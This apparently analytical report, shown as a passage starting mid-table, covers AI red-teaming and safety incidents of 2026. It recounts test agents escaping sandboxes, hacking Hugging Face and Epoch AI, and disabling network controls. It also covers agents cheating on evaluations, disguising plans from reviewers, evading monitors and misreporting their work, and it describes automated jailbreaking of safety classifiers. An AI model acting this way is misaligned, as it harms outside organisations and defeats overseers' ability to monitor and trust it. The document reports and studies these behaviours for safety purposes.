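|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 32% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| One additional layer | 3.7% | 31% | 98% |
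| Two additional layers | 0.4% | 3.7% | 31% |

In this example, adding a layer helps as much as cutting the number of attempts tenfold, for example by banning accounts. Real layers will help less if one attack can defeat several of them at once. An AI red-teamer that can practise against the whole system may find such attacks, so developers should run it against both the whole system and the model alone.

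Bans and identity checks work best against jailbreaks, because the attacker needs an account. They do little against indirect injections, which don't require one, so it is more useful to restrict what the model may do. TechRepublic recommends giving an agent only the tools its task requires and having a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. These limits reduce the harm from a successful injection, but they make the agent less useful because the user has to supervise it more.

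Anthropic combines classifiers, access controls and red-teaming in a similar way, and promises in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to keep these protections at least as rigorous as they are now. But it says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". How well the protections work depends partly on other people's AI, which Anthropic doesn't control.

### AI systems that design the repairs

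If AI systems find flaws faster than people can fix them, a developer also needs a faster way to fix them. GPT-Red supplies attacks to train on, but people at OpenAI designed the training. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, tested whether AI could take over some of the design too (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

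The automated researchers are agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five works on one alignment failure, a way a model departs from what its developers want. The ten failures include jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). An agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method and writes the code. It then trains a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scores the result. The agents share their findings and continue for up to 48 hours.

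For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also reject methods that cause a significant drop in general ability, and test the best remaining methods on a benchmark that the agents never see.

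The agents improved on the original model for all ten failures, including the hidden benchmarks, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. The repairs were often partial, though, and in further experiments on sycophancy the full system closed less than 30% of the gap. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. This supports the worry about training against a single attacker and suggests that a developer should use several different ones.

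For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and choosing the best attempt favours lucky scores. For three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or reduced the model's general ability too much, so the agents had little to beat. The human researchers might also have done better with the time, resources and incentives of a leading AI company.

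An agent nevertheless costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips that train the models, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents could work for 48 hours for about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in an eight-hour day. Even if people have better ideas on average, a developer can afford to test many more of the agents' ideas.

These repairs are not yet ready to protect a product against an AI red-teamer. The jailbreak benchmarks used fixed attacks, so no attacker adapted to the repaired model. The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, a side effect that mostly did not show up in the check on general ability. However, the instruction-following test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

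In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the score came from an automated audit, and Sonnet 5 had spent those hours trying to raise that same score.

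Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden plans to get them past the program that reviewed them. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. However, they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

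## July to November 2026: models attack the tests themselves, and developers pause in part

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied cheated in small ways, but in July 2026, models broke into another company's computers during a test by OpenAI. Other developers then found similar incidents in their own records, and OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work. Neither company halted work because AI had become better than people at red-teaming, but OpenAI did use AI red-teamers to help decide when to end one of the halts.

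### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended them to work separately and without internet access.

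By 8 July, agents running an unreleased research model had found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. Some others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

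OpenAI missed several early signs. One of its teams had noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the evaluations. OpenAI found the agents through an alert on 19 July, 11 days after they regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

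OpenAI already had a monitor that reads its models' step-by-step reasoning, but had not used it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

In July, OpenAI said the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. But METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's later account supports this. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the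 attack did not improve their scores.

Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. A developer also has to protect the scorer, and it cannot count on a suspicious score to reveal an attack.

The difficulty of the test also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. Developers use very hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, but agents that can't succeed honestly have the most reason to cheat. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible. It also found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. This suggests that the risk is greatest when a developer tests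 a model internally without those protections.

### What cheating does to a score

Cheating can make a result useless even when it harms nobody outside the company. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

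Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. The model's estimated time horizon is therefore shorter than the tasks under the first method, longer under the second and equal to their length under the third. Because success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, differences like these can change the estimate by many hours.

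Counting all 40 tasks as failures probably underestimates the model, which might have solved some of them honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out distorts the sample if models cheat more on hard tasks, as OpenAI's agents did. More runs would not help, because the disagreement is about what to count. A developer whose policy required stricter safeguards at 40 hours could not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the threshold.

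### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

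| Model | Result | What the model did when its target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and other credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation |
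| An unreleased research model | Broke into a company's online application | Stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task and mostly believed that the real systems were part of it. That explanation is reasonable, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. The newest model behaved best, and Anthropic says this is consistent with progress but that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

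Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a developer that read 1,000 transcripts would find nothing 96% of the time. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs came from the same scenario, but it suggests that occasional spot checks are of little use. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

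Google had a similar case in May, when Gemini broke into three companies' systems during another test by Irregular and stopped each time, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Irregular said the same fault lay behind the incidents at several developers, so they should not count as independent evidence about the models. UK AISI separately recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

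### An impossible task at Trajectory Labs

In October 2026, the safety research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when they could not succeed. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up.

TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the problem when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

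They agreed to continue on a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access. In offline tests, agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block the network, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company admitted it had not asked for Epoch AI's consent beforehand, and that it now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

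The instructions pushed the agents towards extreme persistence, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use. Epoch AI also says it has not confirmed which model was involved. But Trajectory Labs had left the model's built-in commercial protections on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents, but this experiment is a reason not to assume the same of every developer's safeguards.

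### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability can behave better in tests than in use without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned in training that certain situations resemble tests and that certain behaviour is rewarded in them.

Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of tests and always behaves well in those. If it behaves badly at rate *r* when it believes a situation is real, the developer will measure a rate of bad behaviour of *m* = (1 − *q*)*r*. The true rate is therefore *r* = *m*/(1 − *q*).

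| Share of tests the model recognises | True rate of bad behaviour if the test measures 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

The same reasoning applies to a test that finds no failures. After 3,000 clean runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of those runs as tests, only about 300 are informative, and the bound rises to 1%.

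Developers can't measure *q* directly. They can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down. The newest result comes from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The document reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and is better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

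thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, including silently, and that it is safe to assume future Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond what a rise in visible signs can prove. As a cautious assumption it makes sense, though, because the error in the table grows fastest as *q* approaches 100%.

A model can also mistake real systems for a test. Mythos 5 first suspected that it was on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a test and attacked real systems. Making tests more realistic helps prevent models from recognising them, but also makes it harder for a model to notice when it has left the test and reached a real company. Internet access adds some of that realism, and Anthropic now wants developers to discuss how to weigh this benefit against the danger.

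### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with partial pauses. The table also includes Anthropic's delay in November.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Evidence that Claude models had reached the internet during tests | Cyber evaluations and, later, the riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Other training and evaluations | Several weeks | Safer test environments and closer monitoring, with no stated pass mark |
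| OpenAI, from late July | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Research that met the new security rules | Two weeks | Stronger, red-teamed research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Several weeks | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
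| OpenAI, August | Possible Critical cyber ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules | Astra work that did | Different for each project | A move to a more secure environment |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Red-teaming of the defences and work on less capable models | 11 days | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming |
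| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its instructions and report its actions accurately | The model's planned October release | Development of a successor | Permanent for that model | A version that met OpenAI's standard |
| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Training of its next model | Safety research with additional staff | At least six weeks | A minimum period |

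No developer paused because AI had become better than human red-teamers. In most cases, the developer had seen a model do something dangerous or dishonest. The August restrictions on Astra are the closest to an exception, because a model that is very good at hacking might also be a good red-teamer, but OpenAI imposed them because of the danger to computer systems. When GPT-Red beat human red-teamers in July, OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 and did not pause anything.

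IT Brief UK describes another halt, in which OpenAI paused internal use of one model after problems emerged, then restored limited access with new controls. OpenAI said its models had not seriously circumvented these controls since, although the first version had interrupted work unnecessarily. The company concluded that testing before deployment is essential but misses some behaviour that appears in use. If that is right, a developer should expect some pauses even after a thorough evaluation.

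### Repairs and costs in the summer

OpenAI announced a training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It then reviewed projects one by one and let each resume once it met the new rules. Workloads that run untrusted code now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its networks so that one compromised service cannot give access to the internet. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the most useful research resumed sooner than the rest.

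The new monitoring covers all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

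OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring an activity adds about 20% to the computing power the activity uses. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer that monitored everything would therefore get about a sixth less work done. That loss would continue after the pause ended, and over a year it could easily exceed the work lost in two idle weeks.

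When Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations, it also stopped gathering the information it needs to choose safeguards for new models. A long halt to testing can therefore increase risk if the company keeps training and releasing models. Anthropic planned to secure its own evaluation environments, read transcripts continuously for unexpected behaviour and check its vendors more rigorously. METR was to review the incidents independently.

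### How the September pause began and ended

Despite the repairs, another escape occurred on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Kahn writes that this suggests the August measures were insufficient. He also reports that Transluce AI, an independent research company, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

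The monitoring had improved, however. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it raised an alert about the escape after 15 minutes, compared with 11 days in July. OpenAI ended the training run about two and a half hours later, which was still slow compared with how quickly an agent can act. If the alert was among the most serious, OpenAI's new rule allowed only 30 minutes.

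OpenAI said it would not restart until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming. It did much of that red-teaming with AI. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it built offline environments for training and evaluation and used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across the barriers between their tasks, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

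AI red-teamers therefore helped shorten a pause. People might have needed much longer to find the same flaws, although OpenAI did not publish a comparison. The search also revealed a serious flaw in a data compression tool that many other companies use, and the tool's maintainers have released a corrected version.

The condition for restarting did not rule out every route to the internet. OpenAI said it had found none that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, so there could still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The claim also depends on how well the monitors work, and GPT-6.2 Astra later proved better at evading them in some tests. OpenAI's agents may also have the same blind spots as the models they are meant to contain, especially if both come from the same training.

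An outside check would have made the restart more convincing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the fixes.

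OpenAI lost 11 days of training on its most capable models during the pause. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about an eighth of it in that time if its rivals carried on. OpenAI also stopped giving its models internet access during training, which could make some kinds of realistic practice harder for them, and any such effect would outlast the pause.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

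OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model behind the September escape, because of its results in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

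Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. OpenAI had made this model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same tension had appeared in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents kept going on tasks they could not solve.

The decision also shows that a good result for one version may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's September safety document for GPT-6 Astra had described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But when UK AISI simulated attacks on software suppliers, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The tests covered different situations, so both results may be right, but a developer that relied only on its own tests would have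 missed a serious weakness.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI classified it as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers. It is the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened security for internal use.

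The new model was not clearly safer than the one already on sale. In passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one area where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted it to refuse more high-risk requests. thezvi says this only partly solved the problem.

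OpenAI may have judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6.1 Astra in these respects, even if it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one. But OpenAI published no number for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it. OpenAI also lost about two months of sales of an improved flagship, then priced its successor's tokens 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

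### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues addressed people misusing a released model. During training, the main danger is that the model itself escapes, causes damage or sabotages the company's work, so a safety case for training needs different evidence.

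OpenAI's August announcement names three kinds of protection that such a case could use. Alignment makes dangerous actions less likely, security limits what a model can reach, and monitoring allows staff to intervene. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run in 100, security fails to stop one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 100,000 runs. Over 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape would be 76%.

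These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because a model capable enough to break out of its environment is probably also better at hiding from a monitor. The alignment figure may be the hardest to support, because evaluation awareness can make it look much lower than it is.

Training also changes the model while the developer is relying on earlier test results. In a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both increased as training went on. A safety case based on the model's behaviour at the start would have become outdated during the run. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests at set points and stop training when the results no longer supported the safety case. More frequent tests would slow training but leave less time for a new behaviour to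 develop unnoticed.

In July and September 2026, OpenAI paused after an escape and then decided what it needed to repair. A safety-case requirement would improve on this by making the company state in advance why training was safe, so that outsiders could compare its argument with what happened. But if the company also decides whether its argument is good enough, commercial pressure can weaken the standard, as it can with any voluntary policy.

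### Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

Several people who build these models want companies or countries to slow down together. When OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was time to build tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Fortune connects his remark with a public letter that several leading safety experts signed after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Pachocki said that OpenAI must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it is not confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

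Anthropic called for coordination on safety and pace on 31 August. Two weeks later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and cooperation among countries. Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators by itself, but the other two steps depend on its rivals and governments.

The test incidents support the case for coordination, because models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reached real systems without permission. Every developer needs time to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment, and a common pause would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone. It could also give outside evaluators time to check each developer's repairs before work restarts.

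Anthropic gives another reason in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It thinks automated AI research could make progress too fast for governments and safety researchers to adapt, so that speed itself would become a risk. Its current proposals to governments focus on blocking dangerous releases. By 15 January 2027, it plans either to publish options for controlling the pace of development or to explain why it decided not to.

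Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports that he told companies to run as fast as they can, but to "take a pause and make sure you get it right" if they lose control or doubt that a product is safe.

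The events of 2026 partly support them. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause without any agreement, and OpenAI could still release a new flagship model in November. But most of these pauses lasted only weeks, so they show little about whether a company would stop alone for six months. A company also has to know something is wrong before it can pause. Anthropic discovered its incidents more than three months after the earliest one, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Google learned of its May incident from Irregular in late July.

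President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a race. TechRadar quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins!" This is a strong objection to a slowdown that binds only American companies, because rivals could continue, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. Such an agreement would have to let each country check that the other was complying. The American government would also have to want the agreement, and companies cannot arrange that between themselves.

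Supporters of a slowdown still have to specify what it would cover. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, and Anthropic continued most training during its halt to cyber evaluations. If each company could choose what to stop, all of them might claim to be slowing down while progress hardly changed. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check than a promise about research. But it would not restrain a company that made faster progress with the same chips, which Anthropic expects automated research to make possible.

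## October and November 2026: Anthropic's AI attacker beats its bug bounty

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used an AI system to meet its February goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The goal was meant to prepare for state-sponsored attackers.

*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of targets it has met or changed, describes how the company planned to judge success. The method had to find jailbreaks for the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic would then report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, because this was a research problem.

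### The October result

Anthropic compared its system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The AI and the human participants tried to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products. For each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, Anthropic compared the AI's result with the best human submission. The AI won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

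Anthropic's system had to match the best result anyone had achieved in the bounty. This was a more demanding comparison than OpenAI's for GPT-Red, which apparently compared the AI with a typical human attack.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each side had an even chance of winning each pair, the AI would win all 23 decided pairs about once in 8.4 million comparisons. The pairs are not fully independent, because a jailbreak that works on one classifier may also work on the next. But even if only the eight questions count as separate trials, the AI would win all eight once in 256 comparisons. A built-in advantage for one side is a more serious concern.

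The result also covers less than the goal did, since the comparison used only biological questions and the goal had included chemical weapons.

### Anvil's results in three fields

In November Anthropic published a longer account and named the system Anvil. Anvil runs many Claude agents in parallel, and each adapts its attacks to the replies it gets, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Anthropic's account. Researchers can also give the agents starting ideas. Anthropic built Anvil on an earlier "investigator agent". This was probably one of the three agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), which uncovered hidden goals in tests.

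Attackers may spend months on a model after its release, while its developer has only hours or days to test it beforehand. People had also become slow at finding serious flaws. In one bounty on the biological classifiers, participants worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

| Field | People | Anvil |
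|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Best submissions from bounties lasting weeks to months | More severe jailbreaks for 23 of 24 pairs and a tie on the other |
| Cyberattacks | Success reported in 11 of 22 combinations of task and model, of which Anthropic accepted two | Success in all 24 combinations |
| Leaks of hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests | First serious leak after 435 requests |

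People had also submitted a few candidate universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic compared the best two with three of Anvil's, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

In the cyber tests, the attacker had to get a model with safeguards to complete a whole attack in a simulated environment. Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to get its first success. It completed 118 of the 124 tasks in one set, while Anthropic's best earlier automated system completed 75 with a similar budget. Two teams of outside experts had spent more than 225 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 without finding one.

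The cyber safeguards increased the number of messages an attack took, by up to 28-fold. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. This would discourage a person who types every message, but not necessarily someone with an automated attacker. On the hardest benchmark, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task, which would cost $280 at a hypothetical price of ten cents a message.

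The third field, information security, concerned leaks of the step-by-step reasoning that Anthropic's models do before answering, which Anthropic hides from users. Anvil found its first serious leak with 1/235 as many requests as the experts needed. After sending as many requests as the experts had, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. But the worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage in this field was efficiency and coverage.

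Anvil beat experts who already had some automation. The experts took more than 27 hours to find their first leak, so they must have sent roughly one request per second, which is possible only with scripts.

### How fair the comparison was

Anthropic set the test, owned both Anvil and the classifiers, and judged the results. It had at least announced the goal eight months in advance, so it could not pick a criterion afterwards to suit the results, but the goal's wording, "more substantial in aggregate", left it plenty of room for judgement.

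The human side of the comparison may have been weak. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, about eleven times as long as those in the 430-hour bounty. The four winners of the 2025 public challenge needed an average of 50 hours each. At that rate, 430 hours is enough for at most eight or nine successful attackers. The October comparison drew on bounties against three generations of classifiers, so its total may have been higher than 430 hours.

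The difference in speed also depends on how one counts the hours. The participants' 430 hours, spread over seven weeks, come to less than nine hours a day for all of them together. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many agents may have worked at once. With ten agents, they would amount to 240 to 480 hours of work, about as much as the people did. A developer preparing a release cares mainly about elapsed time, and Anvil is much faster by that measure. To estimate what an attack would cost a criminal, the developer needs to know how much computing Anvil used, which the October update doesn't report.

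Anvil may also have had better feedback than the bounty's participants. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's older system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. A score shows an attacker whether it is getting closer, even when the attempt fails. The bounty terms in force in March gave participants free access to a model with the latest classifiers but did not mention scores (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). When Anthropic opened a bounty in 2025, it limited the number of participants so that it could give "timely feedback" on submissions (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Participants therefore had to wait for a reply, while Anvil could probably see its scores immediately.

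This matters little if Anthropic only wants to find flaws, but more if it wants to know how quickly an outsider with a similar AI would succeed. The company could find out by rerunning Anvil with only a customer's access.

The terms also let Anthropic do safety research with everything participants submit, without further obligation to them. Some of the ideas researchers gave Anvil may therefore have come from the people it was competing against. If so, its jailbreaks would be just as real, but the result would show people and AI together beating people alone.

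Anthropic also decided how severe each jailbreak was. The bounty paid up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, based on criteria that Anthropic applied at its sole discretion. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft of one for cyberattacks. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, so they cannot publish their submissions for others to grade.

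In the cyber tests, the outside experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic rejected nine because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run part of the attack. That rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it. Under the rule, the experts succeeded in 9% of the combinations they tried. Counting all 11 successes, which better reflects the danger to a victim, raises that to half. Anvil succeeded in all of the same combinations even under Anthropic's rule.

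On 13 November, Anthropic published general advice on safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company told developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their tests so others can reproduce them. The October announcement was one paragraph long and did none of this. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the industry's testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

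These doubts mostly concern the size of Anvil's advantage. In the biological tests, its jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so a larger budget can't explain that difference. Anvil probably did outperform the human red-teamers on these classifiers, but only an outside team with access to both sets of jailbreaks could confirm it.

### What Anthropic did with the result

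When its AI attacker overtook its bug bounty, Anthropic recorded this as a safety goal met ahead of schedule, and did not connect it to any decision about releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model. Its next goal for safeguards is to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates suspected misuse with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks.

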